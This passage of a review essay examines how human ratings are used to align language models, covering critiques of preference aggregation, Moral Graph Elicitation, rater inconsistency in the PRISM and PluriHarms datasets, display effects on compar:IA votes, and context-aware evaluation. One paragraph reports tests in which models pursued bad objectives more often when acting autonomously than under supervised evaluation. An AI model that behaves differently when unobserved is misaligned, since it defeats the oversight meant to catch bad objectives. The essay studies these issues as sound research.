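The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and Harsanyi needed a separate argument to show that they should be equal. If some people's preferences have gaps, those people have no utility function to put into the sum.

### Judging an answer as good of its kind

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't conclude that RLHF is useless. They think developers misdescribe what it does.

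Raters asked how well two answers follow a prompt's instructions needn't consult their own wishes. Someone who hates football can say which of two poems praising a team is the better poem of its kind, without wanting to read either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a goodness-of-a-kind judgment. On their reading, ratings are examples from which a model learns a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and the standard is the real target.

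This reading makes it easier to defend averaging over raters, because when people apply the same standard and disagree, the cause is probably error and not just taste. But averaging doesn't correct errors that most raters share. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, a model trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm.

The reading also limits what we can conclude from ratings. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness above truthfulness during training because OpenAI told them to, so their choices can't show whether people in general would rank the two that way. The reading also fits paid raters with guidelines much better than end users, who have usually had no instructions when they click thumbs up and may simply like the answer. OpenAI used such clicks in its 2025 update to GPT-4o, so "preference" is still the more accurate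 word for some training signals.

### Standards for a role

If ratings are evidence about a standard, developers ought to say what the standard is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms that suit its social role, such as the rules of the road for a self-driving car. The standard for a general-purpose assistant is harder to state, and they offer only a sketch. In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows the user's preferences, or that what the user wanted in one setting carries over to another. When the user faces a hard choice, it helps them understand the options and leaves the decision to them. It recognises that the user's values can matter more than a passing request, and it lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them. It may also refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf.

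An individual's preferences still matter on this account, because an assistant can't help without knowing what its user wants, but those preferences don't determine what counts as helping well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate these standards. They draw on contractualism, a family of theories that base moral and political rules on what people could agree to, or could not reasonably reject. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers would favour building it. A contractualist might instead give copyright holders a veto, because they can reasonably object to letting other people's enjoyment decide the matter.

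Stakeholders may not agree on standards for a system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that where a system hardly affects outsiders, people who disagree can each run their own. For other systems, they suggest that developers could use the standards people *would* accept if they bargained. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree more easily on a few principles than on a ranking of every possible outcome. That is plausible, although people who agree on a principle often disagree about cases. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, because whoever predicts what others would accept may have less evidence than a developer with a file of ratings.

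### Where the critics part ways

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects to using either preferences or plain text to represent values. Some of the same people wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, so this isn't independent support. The paper argues that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. For example, a person who puts career ahead of relationships makes the same choices whether the motive is ambition or pressure from other people. Plain text, such as a written constitution for an AI model, doesn't distinguish values from rules or political slogans.

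Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", structured descriptions that include the reasons behind a value and its links to other values. Such a model could record that someone values honesty because it enables trust. They compare the structure to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they talk about. They also want companies, markets and regulators to use these descriptions. At present, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score inside a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market.

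Economists have tried to fix the problems with using preferences by counting only those that people would have if they were fully informed or free from addiction. Edelman and colleagues object that someone must decide what counts as full information, and that preferences can't settle that question. The objection is good, but it also applies to thick models, since someone must decide that love is a value and a fad isn't. In their own comparison of the approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

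Smart and colleagues favour the anthropologist David Graeber's suggestion that value is how people represent to themselves the importance of their own actions, in a form their society recognises. If he is right, a better format for recording values won't achieve much unless developers also study the communities that hold them. Smart and colleagues think even recent work on serving plural values keeps too much of the economists' view of value.

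*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that the trouble starts when developers fix any target and stop revising it, whether the target is a reward model or a list of principles. The argument would also apply to fixed role standards. It combines three older philosophical problems: facts about what people choose don't establish what anyone ought to do, some values have no common measure, and the use of AI changes what the words in a standard mean. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to get users' consent before it acts. If users come to trust the assistant so much that they approve whatever it suggests, it still obtains consent in the original sense, but their approval no longer protects them.

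Spizzirri argues that retraining on fresh data isn't enough, because the model still works towards a fixed target between updates. The proposed remedy is a system whose values keep developing through interaction with people, though Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build one. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed targets are often adequate for narrow tools under outside monitoring, and that frequent updates can keep the mismatch tolerable, but predicts that updates will fall behind as systems become more capable. As evidence of the danger, Spizzirri cites tests in which models pursued bad objectives far more often when they could act on their own than in supervised evaluations. That finding is worrying, but a badly chosen target could explain it equally well.

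### Interviewing people about their values

Moral Graph Elicitation is an attempt to collect values directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely means to something else. When you pick a restaurant for a meal with a close friend, you need it to be open, but you may *value* the intimacy it allows.

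Each participant began with one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do, a parent asked how to deal with a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and a third user asked what weapons the January 6th rioters had used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what an AI model should consider when answering. If the participant offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about a choice they had made, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit until satisfied.

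The cards can separate values that share a name. For "honesty", one card might describe matching claims to the evidence, and another might describe noticing how a listener could misunderstand.

GPT-4 next wrote stories in which a person switched from living by one card to another. Participants read three stories each and said whether the person had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the wiser one for that type of situation. They call the resulting network a moral graph. To find the leading values, they used PageRank, an algorithm that gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value. In one part of the graph, participants judged it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints.

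Klingefjord and colleagues ran the process with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a values card. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process. The researchers showed each participant their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent said the position of their own value was fair. The paper's summary reports this as agreement that the whole graph was fair, but the question was about the position of the participant's own value.

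The finished graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop, where judgments of wisdom ran in a circle. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that people across the political spectrum can agree about which values are wiser. But the arrows cover fewer than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs, and a graph that sparse has few chances to form loops. GPT-4 also chose the pairs and wrote each story to make the move from one value to the other look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A simple check would be to write stories in both directions and see whether participants accept both.

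Another test has a similar weakness. Participants judged which cards would be wise to apply to their chosen question. They picked cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent of the times they saw them). The cards may carry over to new situations, or the result may be due to the software having already selected cards that resembled the participant's own value.

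There was also some encouraging evidence that the method detects relevant experience, though it concerns only one value and one question. Among 60 conversations in which participants said they had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in about 13 (22 per cent). As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank ordering but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

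### Principles from the public, diaries from users

In Collective Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023, members of the public help write a model's principles. Participants submit statements on Pol.is, an online discussion platform, and vote on each other's. The organisers keep statements with broad support across groups that otherwise disagree, and a language model uses the list to judge outputs for training. People can take part without a long interview, and anyone can read the resulting principles.

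Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the method favours vague statements, citing "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun." They ran two Pol.is discussions with comparable samples and report that Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question they asked about legitimacy. They designed Moral Graph Elicitation, so they had a stake in the result. Its participants also had a personal interview, which might make people feel better represented regardless of how their answers were used.

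For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 participants from several disciplines who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks, participants kept a diary of responses that didn't fit the situation, noting what they had wanted, what the model did and how they reacted. They then met in small groups for about three hours to discuss which values had been at risk and to design ways for users to intervene.

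Participants described mostly unexpected responses, failed tasks and social awkwardness, and few abstract ethical violations. The values they identified included research integrity and sustainability. Some wanted sliders or maps for adjusting the model's behaviour, and some preferred not to use the model for certain work. A developer who relies on thumbs up and down would miss that last preference, because people leave no rating when they don't use the model.

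The sample was tiny, and the researchers recruited participants through their own academic contacts. They also asked participants to look for values at risk, so it isn't surprising that they found some. The workshops were a way to generate designs, and Arzberger and colleagues present them as exploratory.

### Do the alternatives escape the problem?

Moral Graph Elicitation still depends on people agreeing with AI outputs. GPT-4 writes both the values card that a participant accepts and the stories that participants judge, so both responses are ratings in the sense used here. If a chatbot turns a participant's half-formed slogan into a thoughtful statement of values, the participant may well approve of it, even if it describes someone a little wiser. The 89.1 per cent figure doesn't show whether the cards were accurate or just flattering. Asking people to pick out their own card from a set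 of equally well-written ones would be a better test.

Klingefjord and colleagues have a reasonable reply. They want a target that the people affected recognise and endorse, and the only way to find out whether people endorse something is to ask them. Unlike clicks, cards also state values openly, so people can dispute them, and let anyone trace a leading value back to the conversations it came from. But endorsing a graph isn't the same as endorsing a model trained on it, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that full legitimacy would depend on what people think of the model's behaviour and its effects on society.

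Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively on role standards, and that preferences can still serve as evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken up part of this proposal with written standards for their assistants, the Model Spec and the constitution, but the companies wrote these themselves. A defender of ratings could fairly object that replacing thousands of raters with a small drafting team gives the public less say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would agree that a standard written without a fair process meets only part of their proposal, and they call for new democratic bodies to provide that process.

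The critics' most testable claim is that reasons carry over to new situations better than rankings do. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to spend 15 minutes either comparing answers or being interviewed, then training a copy of the same model on each group's results. The useful test cases would be those where the two methods predict different behaviour, such as when a chatbot gives an accurate diagnosis after getting every earlier one wrong. Before seeing either model's answer, the participants would say what the model should do and why. If the interview-trained model matched those judgments more often, and outside stakeholders found its behaviour easier to accept, developers would have a strong reason to prefer interviews. If the two models did equally well, the philosophical objections might still be valid, but developers would have little practical reason to pay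 for interviews.

In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues left model training for future work. They suggested that annotators or a language model could rate how well each answer follows the relevant values card, and that developers could train on those ratings. They were already fine-tuning a model on a larger graph, and said they didn't yet know whether users would prefer it.

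## Whether ratings record preferences people hold

Since the 1960s, survey researchers and psychologists have found that people answer questions on which they have no view, and that the views people do report often depend on how they are asked. These findings give reason to doubt that raters prefer one output to another, which both defenders and critics of ratings mostly assume. If ratings of AI outputs are like those survey answers, a developer can predict them accurately and still learn little about what anyone values.

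### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared what the same people told interviewers at different times. On several political issues, their earlier answers hardly predicted their later ones, which suggests that many had no stable opinion to report. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "don't know" as an option can change a survey's results a great deal. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, point out that well-informed people also give non-attitudes when a question is new to them.

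A *constructed preference* is a judgment that someone forms while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down, even though only the form of the answer had changed. In AI training, some developers ask raters to choose between two outputs and others ask for a score, and these methods could likewise rank the same outputs in opposite orders.

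Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording can change people's choices. In a standard example, people respond differently to a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate and one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, though the two rates are equivalent. Their answers still contain some information, since someone who rejects the treatment after reading the mortality rate does care about survival. But a developer who has only that answer can't tell how the person would have chosen after reading the survival rate.

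### Different readings of "helpful"

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have just lost their job. One reply offers sympathy and another explains how to claim benefits. Anna rates the sympathetic reply as more helpful, and Ben prefers the practical one.

Anna and Ben may disagree about what matters most to someone in this position. Or they may agree about that but read the question differently, with Anna taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive and Ben taking it to mean informative. Each might then accept that the other chose correctly, given how the other read the question. Researchers who design psychological tests use the term *measurement non-invariance* when the same question measures different things in different people.

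A reward model receives the same two labels whether Anna and Ben have different values or read the word differently. If their values differ, it may make sense to train a model that adapts to each of them, but if they read the word differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

Asking the raters again won't reveal that they read the criterion differently. Ben will choose the practical reply every time, whatever the order of the replies, so he will pass every test of consistency. Researchers can detect different readings by interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion and by comparing groups statistically. If two groups give the same answers similar scores for accuracy and warmth but different scores for helpfulness, they are probably using "helpful" in different ways.

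### Different scores for the same reply

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, participants scored replies in their own conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of the same 150 user prompts from 0 to 100, without seeing any model replies. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children.

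Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares meaning to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent.

These percentages don't measure how many ratings lack a preference behind them. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts or replies differed in wording, so the rater may have had a reason to score them differently. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. A check in their appendix uses the same similarity threshold but includes 43,933 pairs, and 55 per cent of those are inconsistent. They don't explain the difference. The larger set may include quite different replies to the same message, which people ought to score differently.

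Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which a participant had given different scores to exactly the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted these cases by hand, labeling scores "measurement artifact" if they suggested the rater had misunderstood the task or hadn't read the reply.

| Label | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
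| Non-attitude | 25 | An ordinary reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

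Of these cases, 57 per cent were non-attitudes, but the researchers had selected all 44 because the scores were far apart. They don't report how many identical replies received nearly equal scores, and they acknowledge that the exercise can't show how common non-attitudes are.

The labels also depended on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about the content. They gave this label to all 18 cases involving greetings and pleasantries, seven of the eight involving facts, and none of the 18 involving opinions, contested values or tasks such as writing a story. Someone with no real view about a reply to "Hello" may still have firm views about abortion, and only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, which are the judgments that worry Ghafouri and colleagues most.

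Many of the 44 cases may have another explanation. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the participant scores two replies from one model together, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from different occasions. The two replies can easily be identical if the message is short. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that the participant also chooses one of the two, and that people who have to choose between identical replies may move the sliders apart just to mark their choice.

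Across the dataset, participants rated the replies they chose 81.7 on average and the others 54.1, while an AI judge's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. The judge may have missed real differences, but the larger gap in participants' ratings would also appear if choosing a reply led people to exaggerate the differences. Such exaggeration can't fully explain the "Hello" case, because its three scores must have come from more than one screen.

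### The same request in different words

All 240 inconsistent pairs in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Li and colleagues created their prompts by asking a language model for 11 versions of each request, ranging from benign to clearly harmful. Two prompts on the same subject can therefore differ in harmfulness by design.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that in four of the seven pairs, one prompt is worse than the other. For example, one asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other asks for several days of abuse, including the injuries. A gap of more than 15 points is a sensible response to that difference. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 gaps were in the direction that the researchers themselves expected. (The main text defines the categories differently, but that definition would produce more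 than 240 gaps.)

The other three pairs test the effect of wording, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that both prompts in each pair made the same request. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

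The results for the three pairs have different implications for the argument that errors average out:

- For two questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5 per cent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, and both versions averaged 6.2.
- For two questions about finding security weaknesses in an app, 22 per cent did, but they moved in both directions. The averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so pooling the raters removed nearly all the effect.
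- For the reactor, 24 per cent did, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Pooling left a difference of 15 points.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the decision to count the two prompts about the app as equivalent is questionable. One includes a statement that the security researcher won't exploit the weaknesses, while the other is a request for detailed steps. In a different pair, about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated wish to avoid the risks as a good reason for a lower harm score. Under that rule, the two app prompts would not be equivalent.

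Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13 per cent) gave clearly different scores to equivalent prompts. All this shows that some harm ratings change with wording, but seven pairs of prompts are far too few to estimate how many do.

### Are consistent raters stricter?

Averaging would fail more seriously if unstable ratings tended to lean in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues think they do. They split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and found that the more consistent half rated the prompts about 13 points more harmful. They take this to mean that unstable raters make content look safer than people with settled views think it is.

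However, "consistent" here describes a person's scores across different prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect in a random group of that person's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the person tends to give similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Nobody in PluriHarms rated a prompt twice, so the ratio doesn't measure whether people would give the same prompt the same score again.

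Suppose three prompts about self-harm become steadily more worrying. One rater scores all three 90, while another scores them 10, 50 and 90. If their other ratings vary by similar amounts, the second rater will count as less consistent on the measure, though they may simply have read the prompts more carefully. The second rater also averages 50 instead of 90. People who condemn every prompt on a dangerous subject would therefore look both consistent and strict, even if every rater had firm preferences. The 13-point difference could come from non-attitudes, but it could equally come from this difference in how people rate.

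The same dataset also contains some evidence that raters had real views. Most people's ratios were below 1, so their scores were more orderly than random grouping would produce. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, 100 of a person's ratings and asked it to predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it was given the average ratings of all participants instead. If individual ratings were nearly all noise, a person's own ratings shouldn't predict their other ratings better than everyone's average does. But part of the improvement may just reflect how people use the scale, since some give high scores to everything.

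Ghafouri and colleagues claim that for 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. In the simulation behind this claim, described in the appendix, they repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11.

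Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changes the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. The published figure appears to add two results together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 per cent, but only the first result is relevant to a developer who filters out inconsistent raters. The prompts are also unusual, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline cases, where a small change in the average can move a prompt across the cutoff. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would change if they dropped half the raters at random.

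### Inattention and better noise models

Some of these inconsistencies may arise because the raters weren't paying attention. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) kept only the answers in which participants expressed high confidence. In the researchers' experience with sites such as Prolific, low confidence often meant that someone was rushing or had lost interest, not that they were truly unsure.

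Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases reliably, though they give no separate figures for those people. They add that inconsistency varies with wording and type of content, which pure carelessness wouldn't explain. This argument is reasonable for the reactor prompts, where the average score shifted, but less convincing for the greetings, since people may be least attentive to the dullest items. Neither careless ratings nor non-attitudes are useful evidence of values, but they need different remedies. Better pay or more time might fix carelessness, while people with no opinion need a way to say so.

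Statisticians object that extra noise terms added to a reward model might absorb whatever pattern the inconsistencies have. Ghafouri and colleagues criticize such terms in general for treating empty answers and wording-dependent ones alike, and they reply that standard noise models also handle errors badly when the errors lean in one direction. Their 13-point result supports this reply only weakly, because strictness could explain the result. The reactor pair supports it better, because a 15-point difference remained after averaging over about 90 people.

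A statistician could also add a term for wording, but to estimate it, the developer would need ratings of the same request under at least two wordings, which ordinary preference datasets rarely have. The noise-model objection therefore supports including repeated and reworded items.

### The same answer, shown all at once

The way answers appear on screen can also bias votes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. To save money, the site stored recent answers. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to request a fresh answer or replay a stored one. A fresh answer appeared gradually as the model wrote it, taking a median of 4.3 seconds, while a stored answer typically filled its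 side of the screen in 0.3 seconds.

When visitors picked a winner between a replayed answer and a fresh one, they chose the replayed answer only 22 per cent of the time. Among answers to the same prompt, replaying an answer cut its chance of winning by about 26 percentage points. The site's designers had suggested the opposite, that visitors might favour faster answers.

Stored answers might have been slightly worse, so Chen and colleagues also looked at 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. The same text won 57 per cent of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared at once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, and against similar opponents, the change in display lowers the text's score by

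ln(0.57/0.43) − ln(0.29/0.71) ≈ 1.18

That is slightly more than the 1.10 gap a reward model would learn from a 75–25 majority. A reward model trained on these votes without information about the display would treat the effect as a difference in text quality.

Perhaps visitors like watching an answer appear. Their votes would then record a real preference about the service rather than the text. Chen and colleagues note that if a ranking is meant to measure the whole service, it should include the effect of delivery. But the reasons visitors gave were about the text. When the same text appeared all at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. How fast a text appears has no bearing on whether it is correct, so at least some visitors were mistaken about why they had voted that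 way, or were justifying a choice they had already made.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people may give an answer credit for the effort they can see, or may find it easier to follow when it appears gradually, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Waiting time alone doesn't seem to be the cause, since slower answers were no more likely to win in a separate analysis of about 80,000 votes on answers that all appeared gradually.

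This is stronger evidence than the PRISM cases because the site chose the display at random. The comparison of identical texts wasn't randomised, but it gave a very similar result. However, many of the repeated prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and a single prompt accounted for 19 per cent of the answers in the experiment. The voters were also members of the public, and paid raters with guidelines might be less affected. A developer can avoid this bias by displaying every answer the same way.

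The order of the answers, by contrast, made no visible difference on compar:IA. The answer on the left won 50 per cent of the votes that picked a winner when both answers were fresh, and 49 per cent when both were replays. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend order tests but report no results from them.

### Asking the same question twice

The cheapest way to find out how much rating data is affected is to show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answer. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 a judgment, so repeating 5 per cent adds 500 judgments and $250 to a budget of $5,000.

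When raters choose between two answers, the results would put an upper limit on the share of non-attitudes. Someone who has no opinion and picks at random will contradict themselves on about half the repeats. So if raters contradict themselves on 10 per cent of repeats, at most about 20 per cent of their choices can be random. The true share could be much lower, since people with weak preferences also contradict themselves sometimes. With 500 repeats, the standard error on that 10 per cent would be about 1.3 percentage points.

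The limit holds only if people without opinions choose at random. Someone who always picks the left-hand answer will look perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the answers on the second showing, and someone who always picks the longer answer will look consistent even then. Developers should therefore also reword some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest doing this for 10 to 15 per cent of items and giving different versions to different raters, which requires careful writing but few extra judgments. For example, "Is this response helpful?" could be reworded as "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" would add a criterion.

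They also recommend offering an "unsure" option. If many raters choose it for an item, the criterion may be unclear or people may have no view, and interviews could help establish which. Repeating items after a week or two would test whether preferences last, which is a separate question from whether people held them at the time.

Finding inconsistent ratings wouldn't show that removing them produces a better model. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on all the ratings, another after removing those that failed the repeat tests, and a third after removing the same number at random. The third copy is necessary because training on less data can itself make a model worse. The developer could then compare how well the copies match judgments that new raters give consistently across repeats and rewordings, and how they perform on measures that don't depend on approval, such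 as accuracy. The filter should use actual repeats, because filtering by variation within a theme might just select the strictest raters, and the resulting model could refuse more requests without being any closer to what people value.

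## What a rating leaves out about the situation and the people affected

Even a consistent rater can judge only what is on the screen. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether coffee is good for you. One answer cheerfully lists benefits such as antioxidants and alertness. Another lists the same benefits but warns people with high blood pressure to be careful. A rater who finds the warning fussy may prefer the first answer, which is harmless if the woman is healthy but could hurt her if she has high blood pressure.

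The rater doesn't know about the woman's health and probably can't check the claim about antioxidants. She may be asking because she makes breakfast for her father, who takes heart medication and has never used a chatbot. The advice would affect him, but nobody would ask him to rate it. A rating can therefore leave out the user's circumstances, facts that the rater can't check, and people who neither use nor rate the system, and collecting more ratings of the same kind won't supply any of these.

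### How situations change what a value requires

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, argue that values are "situated", meaning that what a value requires depends on the situation. They count as part of the situation the user's experiences and mood, outside influences such as culture and friends, and the AI system's tone and interface, all at a particular moment. They think three things vary with it, and the coffee question can illustrate each:

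- **What the value means.** One person may think of health as avoiding illness, and another as having the energy to enjoy the day.
- **How to serve it.** Reassurance helps a healthy reader who worries too much, while a reader with high blood pressure needs the warning.
- **How it ranks against other values.** Someone who is dying may care more about the pleasure of a morning coffee than about its effect on blood pressure.

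People who share a value may need different things to serve it, and it is easy to mistake this for a difference in values. Two readers can mean the same thing by health and care about it equally, yet need opposite answers. If each rates the answers for their own use, their ratings will conflict, and a developer who sees only the ratings may conclude that one of them cares less about health.

Arzberger and colleagues give the example of a rater who asks a model for advice about stress. One reply offers practical ways to cope and the other offers sympathy. The rater is under acute stress and chooses sympathy, but the developer's records don't include the rater's stress. The developer then trains the model as if the choice showed a general preference for sympathy over practical advice.

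A single rating shaped by the rater's mood does little harm, since raters in other moods will choose differently. But averaging their ratings produces a model that suits the typical mood, and the ratings don't record when a different reply would be better. Arzberger and colleagues want raters to record their reasons and their situation. They also want systems to ask users about theirs, because developers can't foresee every situation before release. They don't think every situation needs separate treatment, since people in similar circumstances often share values. Their paper is an argument and a research agenda, so it doesn't show how often leaving out the circumstances changes which reply is judged better.

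### What people mean by truthfulness

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) offers better evidence that people use the same word for different values. It analyses the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an AI model. Developers can't easily train on these instructions, which describe in two to five sentences how the model should always behave and average about 40 words.

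One researcher read all the answers and recorded which of about 50 values each participant requested, rejected or had mixed feelings about. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model also coded the whole dataset, and its kappa with the first researcher was 0.51. The counts are therefore approximate, partly because two researchers using the same definitions often read a sentence differently.

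Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent of participants. No other value exceeded 23 per cent. The other 51 per cent may still care about truth, since people wrote down what came to mind, and the same participants gave factuality very high scores when asked to rate it directly on a slider.

Most of those who asked for truthfulness only used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more meant different things by it. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide. Some wanted reliable sources, preferably the consensus of experts, while a smaller group appealed to science or peer review. Others wanted the truth even when it was unpopular, and a few of them objected to political correctness or censorship. Many also wanted the model to admit when it didn't know.

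These definitions could favour different answers about coffee. A reader who trusts expert consensus may be satisfied with official guidance on caffeine, while one who wants all sides may find it incomplete without the dissenting studies. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many participants held each definition. Some definitions are also compatible, since one answer can cite experts, describe the dissent and admit uncertainty. The analysis shows that people can agree on the word but want conflicting things from an answer, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

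On other questions the participants disagreed openly. Of the 229 who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 131 wanted it to and 76 didn't. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 106 wanted them and 38 objected. Participants also attached conditions to their requests, such as that a model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Someone who holds that view will prefer the less human reply unless the user has asked for a human-sounding one. A developer can learn such a condition from ratings only if the data include conversations where the exception applies and conversations where it doesn't, and the prompts show which are which.

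### Giving raters the missing circumstances

The coffee question comes from *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), in which Malaviya, Chang and colleagues tested what happens when raters learn more about the person asking. Of 3,580 questions from five public test sets, three language models all classified 1,881 as needing more context. Language models then generated follow-up questions with possible answers. For the coffee question, one follow-up was whether the user has hypertension (high blood pressure), and the answer was yes. Each question received about nine such details.

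Malaviya and colleagues paid raters to compare answers from three pairs of models. Some raters saw only the question and the answers, while others also saw details about the user. In a third version, the models had these details too, so they could tailor their answers to the user. Three people judged each comparison, for a total of 2,700 ratings. The table gives the percentage of questions on which most raters chose each model. The remaining questions were ties.

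| Models compared | No details | Details for raters only | Details for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 to 49 | 41 to 51 | 53 to 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59 to 38 | 46 to 36 | 56 to 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39 to 54 | 37 to 50 | 49 to 34 |

Giving raters details about the user changed which model came out ahead in two of the three pairs, but only when the models also had those details when writing their answers. Much of that change may therefore reflect which model is better at adapting an answer, rather than how people judge the same answer for different readers.

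The totals could still hide reversals, because Malaviya and colleagues chose only one set of details for each question. A detail that favoured GPT-4o on the coffee question could cancel out one that favoured Gemini on a question about holidays. To detect this, they would have had to show the same two answers once for a reader with high blood pressure and once for a reader without it. Small leads also mean little, because each entry in the table rests on only 80 to 93 questions.

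When only the raters had the details, they agreed with each other slightly more, by about 3 to 5 percentage points, although the increases among human raters were not statistically significant. Raters with the details also gave fewer reasons based on style. AI judges reacted much more strongly. When they saw the details alongside unchanged answers, the leading model changed in all three pairs. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges may therefore get a different result from the same extra information. All these models date from 2024, but the question of what judges know about the reader applies whichever model wrote the answers.

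An answer always suits some readers better than others, so leaving the details out doesn't make it neutral. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary answers suited different kinds of people. The answers seemed to suit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged readers best. This evidence is only suggestive, because human ratings of a sample of answers correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) and weakly for income (0.28).

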